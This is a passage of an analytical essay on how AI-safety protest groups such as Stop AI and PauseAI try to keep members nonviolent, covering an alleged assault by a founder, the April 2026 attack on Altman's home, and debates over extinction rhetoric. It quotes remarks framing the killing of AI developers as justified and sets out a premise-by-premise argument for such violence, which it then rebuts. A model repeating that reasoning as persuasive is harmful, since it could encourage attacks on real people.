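Jonathan Pinckney's *Making or Breaking Nonviolent Discipline in Civil Resistance Movements* (2016) examines why some movements keep their nonviolent discipline and others lose it. It combines statistics on protest events with a comparison of uprisings in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005. Government repression made discipline more likely to break down, and the movements' own preparation also mattered. Serbia's youth movement Otpor trained its activists and repeated a consistent message about staying peaceful, while the more loosely organised Kyrgyz protests ended with crowds storming buildings and looting shops.

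Repression does not explain what allegedly happened at Stop AI, because the police had treated its February blockade mildly and the alleged assault took place in private, after an argument among friends. But Pinckney's work still suggests that a group has to build discipline deliberately and cannot assume that people who agree with a peaceful mission will have it.

PauseAI US requires its volunteers to sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and obey the law. PauseAI also tells people who want to work on its website to sign a volunteer agreement. Signing makes new volunteers think about the rule before a crisis and prevents a later argument about whether they knew of it, though it will not stop someone who is determined to hurt people.

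The American group also checks signs at its protests and sometimes rejects them. It forbids images such as blood and any figure of speech that someone could take as a threat. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid association with extreme views. Enforcing such rules requires organisers with the authority to tell a passionate volunteer to put a sign away, which is easier in a large organisation with a director than among a handful of friends.

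Groups that expect to face police have traditionally used training to make a rule of nonviolence hold. Before the Nashville sit-ins of 1960, students took turns playing hostile bystanders and practised not hitting back. War Resisters League's *NVDA Agenda* (2026) outlines a training session in nonviolent direct action that lasts four to five hours or more. Trainers open by asking any police officers in the room to identify themselves, and explain that the group is nonviolent and has nothing to hide.

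Such training mostly prepares people for provocation by outsiders. A group like Stop AI also needs to prepare its members for losing a vote, months without progress, and a friend who starts to talk differently about violence. Those situations are much closer to what Stop AI's members faced in November than a police line is.

The table compares the safeguards that the groups are known to have used.

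| Safeguard | PauseAI or PauseAI US | Stop AI in November 2025 | Whether it bound Stop AI's founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Nonviolence and obedience to the law | Nonviolence, with lawbreaking allowed | Kirchner had endorsed it in public many times |
| Signed agreement | Required of volunteers | No known requirement | Apparently not |
| Checks on signs and wording | Organisers can reject a sign | Members discussed wording at meetings | Kirchner reportedly said he would go ahead alone |
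| Ban on violent talk | Yes | Yes | No known penalty for Reichstadter's 2024 post |
| Training in nonviolence | No known programme | No known programme | Apparently not |
| Shared leadership | Separate global and US organisations, each with its own head | One elected leader, in office since 28 October | Kirchner could no longer decide the message himself |
| Control of money | Not known | Another member could refuse a request | Yes: Kirchner did not get the money |

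Control of money is the only one of these measures that clearly stopped a founder from doing something he wanted. Stop AI wrote in its November statement that it had "prevented him from accessing the funds", and it did not need to know what he wanted them for. A financial rule is easier to apply because the person applying it only has to check whether the group has approved the expense, not decide whether a friend is dangerous.

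But the refusal came from one man, who said he was punched for it. It would be safer to require two people to approve any large payment, ideally through a bank that won't release money without both approvals. Then nobody could get the money by frightening one person, and a refusal would feel less personal. Small groups often avoid such rules because they are slow and seem to imply distrust. They are much easier to introduce when everyone is getting along and when they apply to the founders first.

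Stop AI's election may also have been a safeguard, but Hall had been leader for only nineteen days when the planning meeting fell apart. The vote had given the group a legitimate way to overrule a founder, and being overruled may have been part of what upset Kirchner. By April 2026 the group had five co-leaders. With several leaders, someone other than the alleged victim can deal with an assault, and a disagreement is less likely to become a contest between two people.

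Kaufmyn told Morgan that members of Extinction Rebellion were also mentoring Stop AI in "regenerative culture", their term for building healthy relationships through mutual care. It is too early to know whether this has made Stop AI any safer, but it does at least address the strain inside the group, which a pledge or a sign check does not.

### Reichstadter's post about a bullet

Stop AI had an opportunity to show how its rule applied to a founder in September 2024, about a year before the lockdown. As the first blockades began, Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger they were creating, "many would have a bullet put through their head". Weiss-Blatt later republished the remark in Techdirt.

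The sentence is conditional and contains no name, plan or call to shoot anyone. Reichstadter could have said that he was making a point about how calmly society treats an extreme danger. Police would have had little to act on. But a group's rule can be much stricter than criminal law, and this post described killing AI developers as a reasonable precaution. PauseAI US, which bars even figurative language that someone might read as a threat, would not have allowed it on a placard. The post also seems plainly worse than a joke, and Stop AI said it did not permit jokes about violence.

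Stop AI may have adopted its ban on jokes after September 2024, or somebody may have spoken to Reichstadter in private, but there is no known public correction or penalty. He remained one of the group's two main organisers well into 2025, and nobody can fairly assume that he eventually left because of the post.

A founder's words matter more than a newcomer's because new members learn from founders what the group really tolerates. The post called for a prompt public retraction, with suspension if he refused. That would have done Stop AI very little harm in 2024, and it would have established, while nobody was in danger, that the rule applied to the people who wrote it.

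A rule about speech probably would not have identified Kirchner, the founder who later caused the alarm. He had repeatedly declared his commitment to nonviolence, and friends told Tiffany that they believed him. Reichstadter wrote about bullets, but nobody has accused him of assaulting anyone. Rules about speech are useful for setting standards, but a group that relies on them to find dangerous members may watch the wrong person.

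### Internal brakes on escalation

In *The Internal Brakes on Violent Escalation* (2019), Joel Busher, Donald Holbrook and Graham Macklin asked why groups that accept some violence usually commit less than they could. They studied British and transnational jihadists, the British extreme right in the 1990s, and the British animal liberation movement from the 1970s to the early 2000s. From these cases they identified five kinds of "internal brake", meaning something members themselves do that holds violence back. The typology helps show where Stop AI's restraint was weak, although it does not measure how well each brake works, and Stop AI was far more peaceful than any of the three movements.

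A *strategic* brake is the belief that less violent methods work as well or better. Stop AI relied heavily on this brake through its use of Chenoweth's research. It was also the brake that disappointment could most easily weaken, because every month without progress seemed to be evidence against the belief.

*Moral* brakes are norms that make violence wrong or shameful. Stop AI expressed them after the lockdown, when it wrote that it wished no harm on anyone, "including the people developing artificial superintelligence". Its earlier proposal had treated violence mainly as a method that would fail. Reichstadter's post was worse, because it treated the killing of developers as something they might deserve.

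The third kind of brake, which Busher and colleagues call *ego maintenance*, depends on how members see themselves. People who think of their group as nonviolent will avoid acts that would make them feel they had betrayed it. Stop AI repeatedly described itself as nonviolent, so this brake was probably strong for active members. But it depends on belonging to the group, so it may no longer have restrained Kirchner once he was out.

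Busher and colleagues also found that violence becomes harder when a group's members see differences among their opponents, or recognise them as human beings with whom they might one day agree. Stop AI did the opposite when Reichstadter wrote of OpenAI, "These people want to see you dead." At the group's last public event of 2025, a vigil outside San Francisco City Hall, a speaker prayed for the protection of all human lives, including those of AI company employees, and called their lives sacred. That was a marked change, although it came after Kirchner had gone.

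*Organisational* brakes are leaders, procedures and structures that make violence less likely. Stop AI had its election and its control of the money, which both limited Kirchner in November but no longer applied to him after he left. Four of the five brakes work mainly through a person's ties to the group, and even the strategic one needs somebody to argue the case. Expulsion, even when it is necessary to protect other members, may therefore remove much of what had restrained the person expelled.

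### The April 2026 attack and a question on a forum

The attack on Altman's home tested these rules on someone who never belonged to either group. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb that set fire to an exterior gate, and ran away. Police say he was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Less than an hour later, he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. Nobody was hurt at either place.

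Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to California to kill Altman. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), says that he struck the building's glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Officers reportedly found incendiary devices, kerosene and a lighter. He was also allegedly carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", which called for killing AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses. Prosecutors say that he admitted in the document to trying to kill Altman, and that he emailed a version to his former college that day.

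Moreno-Gama faces a state charge of attempted murder and federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law. He has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment. A judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

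It is too early to call him a lone attacker. In *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, Maxwell (2026) reported in June that police wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. They thought she might have been involved, although the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Both protest groups had come across him online. Stop AI wrote on X that he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Someone answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting. Stop AI said this happened several months before the attack, so it is unclear whether the exchange came before or after Kirchner's disappearance. Stop AI has a strong interest in showing that it behaved properly, but its account is specific and nobody appears to have disputed it.

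He had been a member of PauseAI's server on Discord, a chat platform, for about two years and had posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said none of them contained an explicit call to violence. On 3 December 2025, less than two weeks after the OpenAI lockdown, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Elmore told Goldman that he had gone no further in PauseAI's onboarding and had no official role, and that the server was separate from PauseAI US's own channels.

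The answer Moreno-Gama got on Stop AI's forum was correct. A group that lets people discuss violence may encourage others to join in, and most volunteers aren't trained to handle such conversations. A warning followed by a ban is simple and treats everyone alike. It also tells someone with violent ideas exactly what to stop saying. Moreno-Gama had not broken the rule when he asked about it, and moderators saw nothing more from him after the reply.

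He could have asked for many reasons, such as worry about a careless joke or curiosity about how the group handled arguments over self-defence. Even so, the question was unusual enough to justify a private reply asking why he wanted to know and whether he was all right. A moderator could have sent one without relaxing the ban. He might have ignored it or lied, and there is no good reason to think that one conversation would have prevented the attack. But moderators who only remove violent talk have no way of finding out why someone raised the subject.

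PauseAI had published a fuller procedure by the middle of 2026, though it is unclear whether this existed before the attack. The group's *Code of Conduct* allows responses to a breach ranging from an informal conversation or a warning to a permanent ban and a referral to the authorities. Its *Safeguarding Protocol* requires Discord moderators to pass concerns to a named contact, who assesses any immediate risk and keeps a confidential record. People can report a concern without being certain that harm is occurring.

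Most of the protocol is about protecting participants, especially children, from abuse, so a moderator might not think to use it for a member who might hurt an outsider. It does allow PauseAI to share information without consent when there is a "risk to the wider community", so adding an example of such a member would be a small change. The written record may be the most useful part, because moderators come and go, and a remark that looked trivial at the time may look different beside another a few months later.

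The two most suggestive remarks in this case appeared on different groups' forums, the question about violence on Stop AI's and the post about it being "time to actually act" on PauseAI's. A harmless person could easily have made either remark, and together they look much more alarming now than they would have then. PauseAI had not worked with Stop AI since the split, and the two groups are not known to have shared information about him. They could agree to do so in future when a moderator has a serious concern, but sharing the name of everyone who asks an awkward question would be unfair to nearly all of them and would teach the few dangerous ones to keep quiet.

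## Warning of extinction without making violence seem justified

The meeting that broke up on 16 November 2025 was about wording. Others in Stop AI doubted Kirchner's gloomier messages, and within days people outside the group were asking whether messages like those had made him dangerous. Any group that believes, as Stop AI does, that everyone may soon die has good reason to tell people. But somebody who hears that a handful of companies are about to kill everyone may conclude that anything is justified to stop them.

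### The case that the rhetoric was at fault

Weiss-Blatt made this case well before the lockdown, asking on Twitter in December 2024 whether the Stop AI movement was "creating the next Unabomber". The Unabomber was Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against modern technology. A year later, in Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt listed slogans such as "AI Will Kill Us All" and "Close OpenAI or We're All Gonna Die!" and argued that talk of imminent doom could radicalise vulnerable people. Weiss-Blatt later told Goldman that such talk could radicalise young, anxious followers "even without explicit calls for violence".

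City Journal made a similar argument within days of Kirchner's disappearance. It noted that Stop AI's website said the group aimed to prevent "human extinction in 1-3 years", and that the group had held regular "Stop AI or We're All Going to Die" protests since April 2024. At one of them, a person dressed as a robot with an OpenAI logo pretended to shoot a handcuffed man in the head. The magazine wrote that Kirchner and Stop AI together presented "the near-exact conditions necessary to create a righteous assassin". The skit cast OpenAI as the killer, so it hardly encouraged anyone to shoot developers. Even so, PauseAI US, which doesn't allow even pictures of blood, would surely have stopped it.

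Kirchner's own statements are the most important part of the case. He dismissed criminal records on the *For Humanity* podcast in October 2024 and also said, "I'm willing to DIE for this." He wanted an aggressive prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the "attempted murder of eight billion people". In other interviews that Weiss-Blatt found, he said that scientists' work was "putting my family at risk" and that saving loved ones was "the primary emotional thing driving us".

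Weiss-Blatt describes Kirchner as having said that almost anything he did was justifiable, which is more than he says in the quotations. His willingness to die does not imply a willingness to kill, and in wanting a prosecutor to bring charges he was asking the state to act. His remarks about criminal records are more troubling, because he gave a reason to ignore the law without saying when that reason would no longer apply.

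Kirchner also doesn't fit the picture of a radicalised follower well. He cofounded the group and was one of its main speakers, so he produced its rhetoric as well as hearing it. He may have talked himself into despair, or he may already have been frightened and chosen words to match. The only act of violence anyone has accused him of was against a colleague who also feared AI, in a dispute over money. If the slogans contributed, they did so indirectly, by adding to the strain he was under.

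Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, makes the narrower claim that an apocalyptic mindset inclines people to think any measure is justified. This is easier to defend because it describes a tendency, and it can be true even if nearly everyone with the mindset is harmless. It also locates the danger in the step from "the stakes are enormous" to "anything goes", and a group can try to discourage people from taking that step without giving up its warning.

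Some of the criticism came from within the movement. Remmelt Ellen, the Stop AI organiser who had argued at length that AI would eventually wipe people out, still thought the danger was real but pleaded with others to stop naming 2027 as the year.

If frightening language is to blame, AI companies are partly responsible. After the attack on Altman's home, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that he and other industry leaders have said AI could lead to mass unemployment or mass destruction. Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, lists more such statements in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), including Elon Musk's description of AI as a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization". Abrams wants companies to be open about risks but to base what they say on "facts and not fear". This is sensible advice for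 avoiding exaggeration, but it is little help to someone who has looked at the facts and found them frightening.

### The comparison with the Zizians

Weiss-Blatt warns that the movement already has a "murder cult", the Zizians. This small group around Ziz LaSota grew out of the Bay Area's rationalist community, made up of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom worry about AI. Abrams reports that the Zizians have links to six deaths. City Journal mentions the killing of an 80-year-old landlord in the East Bay and a shootout with Border Patrol agents in Vermont.

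Writers disagree about what AI had to do with the killings. According to Abrams, LaSota came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence as a way to stop it. City Journal, which had good reason to use the Zizians against Stop AI, says the killings apparently resulted from petty grievances or psychosis and had no immediate connection with AI activism. City Journal's reading seems more plausible, because a landlord and a border guard are strange targets for people trying to prevent superintelligence.

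The magazine also says that LaSota was fixated on Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes anyone who knew it might exist and failed to help build it. Someone who took that seriously would have a reason to help AI developers rather than attack them. The Zizians show that people preoccupied with AI can become violent, as can people preoccupied with many other things, but they are poor evidence that warning the public about extinction leads to murder.

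### "If you really believed it"

After the April 2026 attack, many people online accused AI safety campaigners of being either dangerous or insincere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, collected examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026). One person asked Elmore why she didn't bomb a data centre if stopping AI was so important. Another wrote that nobody could coherently believe a man was going to cause human extinction and also insist that no one stop him by force.

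Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Extinction from AI is near.
2. It is permissible to do anything that lowers the risk of extinction.
3. Violence against the people building AI lowers that risk.

It follows that violence against them is permissible, but not that anyone has to commit it. A person could accept all three premises and still refuse, just as people refuse to do many things they think are allowed. So the taunt that peaceful campaigners can't really mean what they say fails even if every premise is true. To make it work, a critic would have to claim that preventing extinction makes violence a duty, which is much harder to defend than the claim that it excuses violence.

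The case for violence also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing peaceful would work as well in the time available. Few people would choose violence if they thought a law could achieve the same result. Predicting extinction at a very near date is therefore much more dangerous than predicting it at a distant one. Someone who thinks there is one year left may feel that elections and treaties are already useless, while someone who expects thirty years can wait for them.

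**Is extinction near?** Weiss-Blatt thinks the fear is imaginary, and anyone who agrees can reject the first premise, but Stop AI obviously can't. Being less certain doesn't help much. Even a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying means about 800 million expected deaths, so somebody who accepts the other two premises will reach the same conclusion. Campaigners may have good reasons to soften their forecasts, but they still need another answer to this argument.

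Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone depends on how such a machine would work, not on whether believing it might inspire a crime. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), where he mocks critics who say people must not spread a belief in extinction because it could justify violence. He is right, and if the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than an attacker would cause. But this defends only the warning itself. Campaigners can say that a company may cause a catastrophe without chanting it, putting a date on it or calling the company's staff murderers.

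Yudkowsky mostly argues that violence would not lower the risk. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the company down tomorrow, he writes, its owners would replace him. Researchers who lost one employer would go to another, and companies would buy the chips that a ruined rival no longer needed. Work could continue in other countries. Stopping 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity, because in his view everyone would still die, only slightly later. He thinks only an international ban could work, so a person who attacks an executive commits a terrible act and saves nobody. He compares such an attack to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer.

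One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay objected that the puppy comparison misses how a would-be attacker thinks, since Altman has some connection to AI, while puppies have none to cancer. The attacker might hope to gain time or to frighten others out of the field. Yudkowsky's answer about replacement addresses most of that, but a desperate person might still think "slightly more time" worth having.

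The effect on everyone else is a better reason to expect violence to make things worse. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that it would turn complicated technical debates into crime stories and could take away the influence careful critics still have over policy. It adds that a crisis would promote leaders who are comfortable with secrecy and confrontation, nearly the opposite of what a safety campaign wants. After the April attack, the political communication scholar David Karpf observed that violence reliably sets off a rush to discredit whatever movement people associate with it. A few weeks of delay would not be worth these harms.

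The experimental evidence is weaker than campaigners sometimes suggest. Another commenter under the essay summarised a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about violent or nonviolent protests. Reading about nonviolent protest raised support for the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about violent protest lowered it by 0.04 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no effect. Wasow's study of 1960s protests suggests that violence hurt the cause more than this.

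All this makes the practical objection fairly strong, but it depends on forecasts about companies, governments and public opinion, and someone who is already losing hope can always dispute those. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked what people should do when the law refuses to act. Yudkowsky's reasoning implies that violence would still not save them, which is logical but offers little comfort.

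Mowshowitz rejects the idea that anything is permissible if it lowers the risk of extinction, writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". A protest group needs this answer more than any other because it doesn't depend on current events, so even a member who has given up on marches, blockades and Congress can still accept it.

Anyone considering killing to prevent extinction has to guess at the danger, at the effect of the killing and at what would happen otherwise, usually while frightened and angry. Philosophers can invent a case in which one killing would certainly save eight billion people, and many who oppose violence would hesitate over it, but nobody is ever in that position. Yudkowsky made a version of this point years ago in his essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", and he referred people to it again in April. He argued that people so easily persuade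 themselves a harmful act is for the best that they should distrust any reasoning that leads there.

If great stakes could justify anything, they would justify it for anyone sure of being right, on either side of the AI debate. Mowshowitz reports that some AI enthusiasts have made threats against AI's critics, on the theory that AI will cure diseases and so anyone who delays it is a murderer.

Yudkowsky wants a treaty that would keep the specialised chips used for large AI models in a limited number of supervised data centres, and he accepts that governments might have to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Critics think this contradicts his opposition to private violence, and one told him that his views justified violence of any kind. He replied that lawful force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A country that knows the rule can avoid attack by complying,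 but nobody can comply with the private rules of a stranger carrying a petrol bomb. A commenter objected that governments can be capricious too. That is true, and it is a good reason to limit their powers, but it doesn't justify private attacks.

The same distinction applies to Stop AI. According to Techdirt, a since-deleted version of its proposal demanded life imprisonment for anyone who broke its limit on training neural networks. That penalty would have been extraordinarily harsh, but it would have required a legislature to pass it and a court to convict. Kirchner's call for a prosecutor likewise sought action through the legal system.

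People who post "if you really believed it" usually don't want campaigners to become violent. Mowshowitz describes a trap in which campaigners look like monsters if they endorse violence and frauds if they condemn it. But an isolated and frightened person may miss the irony in these posts. They permit violence much more plainly than any of Stop AI's slogans did, and people who dislike doomsday rhetoric because it might radicalise somebody should be at least as worried about these posts.

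### What surveys and experiments can show

The most common reply to Weiss-Blatt is that most people who fear extinction never consider violence, and polls support this. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 38 per cent of US adults were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. About 100 million people are in the very concerned group alone, and very few people have been publicly accused of planning or committing violence because of that fear.

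However, being concerned is a much weaker state of mind than Kirchner's, since a person can be very concerned about something that probably won't happen for decades. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll with a more direct question. Of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, yet only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. So most people who say they expect extinction don't even rank AI among their top two issues, let alone treat it as a reason to attack anyone. This also counts against the idea that a sincere believer must do something drastic, because people can hold an alarming belief and still get on with their lives.

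These figures can't show that the belief is harmless. Most drunk drivers get home safely, but drinking still causes crashes. To find out whether the belief raises the risk of violence, researchers would have to compare how often people who hold it and similar people who don't commit attacks. There have been far too few attacks for that, so they study attitudes instead.

The closest study, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, is about belief in the end of the world generally. Matthew Billet and three colleagues ran six pilot studies and then surveyed 1,409 Americans, nearly a third of whom said the world would end in their lifetime. They asked respondents how soon the end would come, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control they personally had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic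 beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action. Those who expected a divine end were less likely to support preventive measures.

A near end caused by humans is exactly what Stop AI warns of, so this looks bad for the group. But "extreme action" in the study meant three options, which Felton (2026) quotes in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*: spending 10 per cent of America's GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. The first is a budget decision. Supporting the overthrow of the government is much more worrying, but even that is not the same as approving of an attack on an engineer. The survey also measured beliefs and attitudes at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Someone who already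 wants to overthrow the social order may find it easy to believe that the end is near.

Surveys about civil war have the same ambiguity. *Public opinion on civil war in the USA as of mid-2024* reports that in 2023 only 5.7 per cent of American adults strongly expected a civil war within a few years. Of those who did, 38.4 per cent also strongly agreed that the country needed one "to set things right". It also reports that both views were more common among people more willing to take part in political violence. Some people evidently both expect a disaster and want one, although most of those who strongly expected a war did not strongly agree that it was needed. The comparison with Stop AI is even looser, because its members desperately did not want the catastrophe they expected.

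Experiments can give better evidence about causes because researchers decide who sees what. The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe describes one on Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. Before the 2010 midterm elections, he showed people short political messages that differed only in their metaphors. In the plain version, a politician promised to "work hard to get our economy back on track", while another version used mildly violent language. The violent metaphors increased support for violence against political leaders among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults, but not among all participants.

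Kalmoe's experiment assigned readers to versions at random, so the language must have caused the difference. That difference was in questionnaire answers given moments after reading. The experiment also tested metaphors of fighting, and "We're All Gonna Die" is not a metaphor. The result is therefore a good reason for Stop AI to avoid talk of war and enemies, but only a weak reason to avoid talk of extinction.

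In later work, Kalmoe (2017) found that aggressive metaphors made strong partisans with aggressive personalities more likely to take part in politics and discouraged strong partisans who were low in aggression from doing so. This matters to a small group even if nobody attacks anyone, because violent language may gradually attract the people who are hardest to keep peaceful and drive calmer ones away.

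Praise for actual violence may do more than warnings of extinction to make violence seem justified. In December 2024 a gunman killed the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York, and some people treated Luigi Mangione, the man police arrested, as a folk hero. Dolan (2026) describes a study that found Democrats' support for violence against Republicans rose after the arrest, although the killing had no obvious connection with either party. Mowshowitz thought the most frightening response to the attack on Altman's home was the Instagram comments cheering it, which came from members of the public with no apparent interest in extinction. This evidence suggests that a protest group should worry at least as much about anyone who admires an attacker as about its own forecasts of extinction.

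Survey figures like these should be read with caution anyway. In *American Support for Political Violence is Low*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) challenge surveys in which up to 44 per cent of Americans appeared to support political violence. They argue that vague questions and inattentive respondents inflate such figures. People who tell a pollster that violence is sometimes justified also almost never commit it.

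None of this can settle what happened to Kirchner. Constant talk of imminent death could plausibly have made his despair worse, but it is equally plausible that despair drew him to such talk. Mowshowitz made the same point about the man accused of the April attack, saying it was impossible to know how much PauseAI's rhetoric had affected him and how much he had sought it out.

Other causes have faced this uncertainty. Some environmentalists have burned buildings, and a few opponents of abortion have murdered doctors. Most people don't conclude that climate change is a myth or that every opponent of abortion is a terrorist, and it would be just as unfair to judge the campaign against superintelligence by its worst adherent. Lubrano, the anti-technology extremism researcher, similarly told Goldman that violence shouldn't be blamed on the mere existence of such groups.

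The abortion comparison still contains a warning, because those who killed doctors often said they were preventing the murder of children, a phrase that peaceful campaigners used every day. Those campaigners did not commit the killings, but their description of abortion made killing doctors sound like rescuing children.

### Choosing the words

The best reason to stop calling AI developers murderers is that both law and ordinary morality let people use force to stop a murder in progress, so the word implies that force is allowed. "These people are murdering your family" comes close to a call for violence, whereas "This technology may kill everyone" leaves open what to do next. Reichstadter's 2024 post about a bullet shows how short the step from accusing people of murder to justifying violence can be.

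Stop AI used the word "murder" freely, describing its blockades as an attempt to slow OpenAI in "their attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth". This is inflammatory and also inaccurate, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill, and hardly anyone at OpenAI wants to kill the human race. Most of its staff presumably think the technology will turn out well. "Reckless" would have expressed what Stop AI believed, and people don't generally think it's permissible to shoot someone for being reckless.

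Mowshowitz draws a similar line. He wants campaigners to drop the words "murderer" and "evil", even where they think the words are accurate, and to stop saying that the AI companies brought an attack on themselves. But he defends "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" for people who believe it, because it is a claim about cause and effect rather than guilt. Volunteers can check a placard against this rule in a few seconds, and they don't have to pretend to be less worried to follow it.

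Dates are harder to handle, because a group that sincerely expects superintelligence within three years can't honestly say thirty. But precise predictions have a poor record. Stop AI's first website reportedly warned of runaway self-improvement and doom from any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, a figure the group later dropped. Companies have since trained dozens of models with over a hundred times as much computing, and none has caused human extinction. By about the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his forecast for superintelligence to 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. His new forecast didn't include a date for the end of humanity.

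This doesn't prove that the danger is remote, since forecasts can also move closer, but it does show the risk of putting a year on a banner. If the year passes quietly, the public stops listening. Until then, the members who took the date most seriously have to watch the months run out. Heeding Ellen's plea about 2027 would have spared them that. A group could instead give a range, explain what would change its mind, and tie its urgency to a decision that somebody is about to make, such as a vote on a bill. People could then act on the vote instead of mostly waiting in fear for a date.

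Stop AI's 99 per cent estimate of the risk put off natural allies and was unnecessary. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When asked about pace, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Very few of these people can have been 99 per cent sure of extinction. A campaigner who believes the risk is 99 per cent should say so when asked, but a much smaller risk is enough to justify caution.

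Figures like these also give frightened people a reason to think that peaceful methods might work, which Stop AI's slogans did not. In September 2026 a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, fairly complained that he had not answered the most essential question, "What are we supposed to do about it?" A warning that gives people nothing to do leaves unchallenged the unstated assumption in the argument for violence, that nothing peaceful can succeed in time. In a statement quoted by The Verge, PauseAI makes the related point that the alternative to organised movements is not silence but "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone".

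Members have to be able to believe that the group's plan could work. Stop AI's plan needed millions of participants, and members who put their hope in a plan like that can despair when they realize how hard that number is to reach. Smaller aims, such as independent testing or a first committee hearing, would give members some chance of seeing a result. But a member who thinks only a total ban can save anyone may regard those results as worthless. Leaders would have to argue, and believe, that partial measures gain time or make a ban more likely.

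Hall had started to move Stop AI in this direction before the lockdown. His more hopeful message changed the group's emphasis but not its cause, since Stop AI's proposal had already listed mass job loss and "many other problems" alongside extinction. The change was a good one because people who join to protect jobs, or because they distrust powerful companies, have reasons to keep going that don't depend on the world ending by a certain date. Members who joined for different reasons are also less likely to talk each other into a panic.

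But Kirchner disliked the new tone. To someone who feared for his sister's life, or who believed what the banners said, a cheerful slogan could easily have sounded like a lie. That is no reason to keep the old slogans, and nothing suggests that the hopeful ones caused the alleged assault. But a group changing its tone should explain to its most frightened members that it still takes the danger seriously and has changed only how it talks about it. Hall had very little time to do this.

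In April 2026, Stop AI said that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements", Goldman reported. The group had earlier promised never to turn violent, and the new commitment also covers what members say, although the group has not said whether that includes calling anyone a murderer.

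## Judging whether a member has become dangerous

On Monday 17 November, the day after the alleged assault, Stop AI's members had to judge whether Kirchner might hurt somebody else. He had apologised but had also reportedly given up on nonviolence. As his friends, they knew far more about him than a stranger would, but they had strong reasons to hope he wasn't dangerous.

Psychologists, police officers and security staff use *threat assessment* to try to judge, from a person's conduct and circumstances, whether that person is moving towards violence. *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners* (Almond, Zamany and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to US Secret Service research on attacks on public figures. Assessors interview the person if they can, talk to people who see him or her often, and check police and other records. They usually follow a structured guide, but the final judgement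 is their own. About half of US states require schools or universities to have a threat assessment team, according to *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs and Targeted Violence* (2024), but a protest group of twenty people has nothing comparable.

Assessors look mainly at what a person has done and whether it differs from their past behavior, and they give little weight to opinions. In *Lone-Actor Grievance-Fueled Violence*, a review of research on people who attack alone, Ebbrecht (2025) writes that there is "no conveyor belt" from radical views to violent action. Even an open threat is less informative than it sounds, because many angry people never carry out their threats, and someone with a real plan has good reason not to warn the target.

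The method is suited only to planned violence. Someone who hits a colleague during an argument may never have had a plan for anyone to notice.

### The eight warning behaviours

The best-known list of signs to look for comes from the American forensic psychologist Reid Meloy. *The Role of Warning Behaviors in Threat Assessment* (Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2012) proposed eight "warning behaviours", described as "acute, dynamic, and particularly toxic changes in patterns of behavior". A person can show them before anyone knows who the target is. The TRAP-18, a guide for assessing possible terrorists of any ideology, combines these eight with ten slower-moving characteristics, such as a personal grievance (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020, *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*).

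Almond and colleagues tested the list on 257 adults in the United States and Canada who said they had threatened somebody between 2015 and 2020. After the threat, 133 committed or attempted violence, ranging from a shove to attempted murder, and 124 did not. The table gives the share of each group that reported each behaviour.

| Warning behaviour | What it means | Violent after the threat | Not violent |
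|---|---|---|---|
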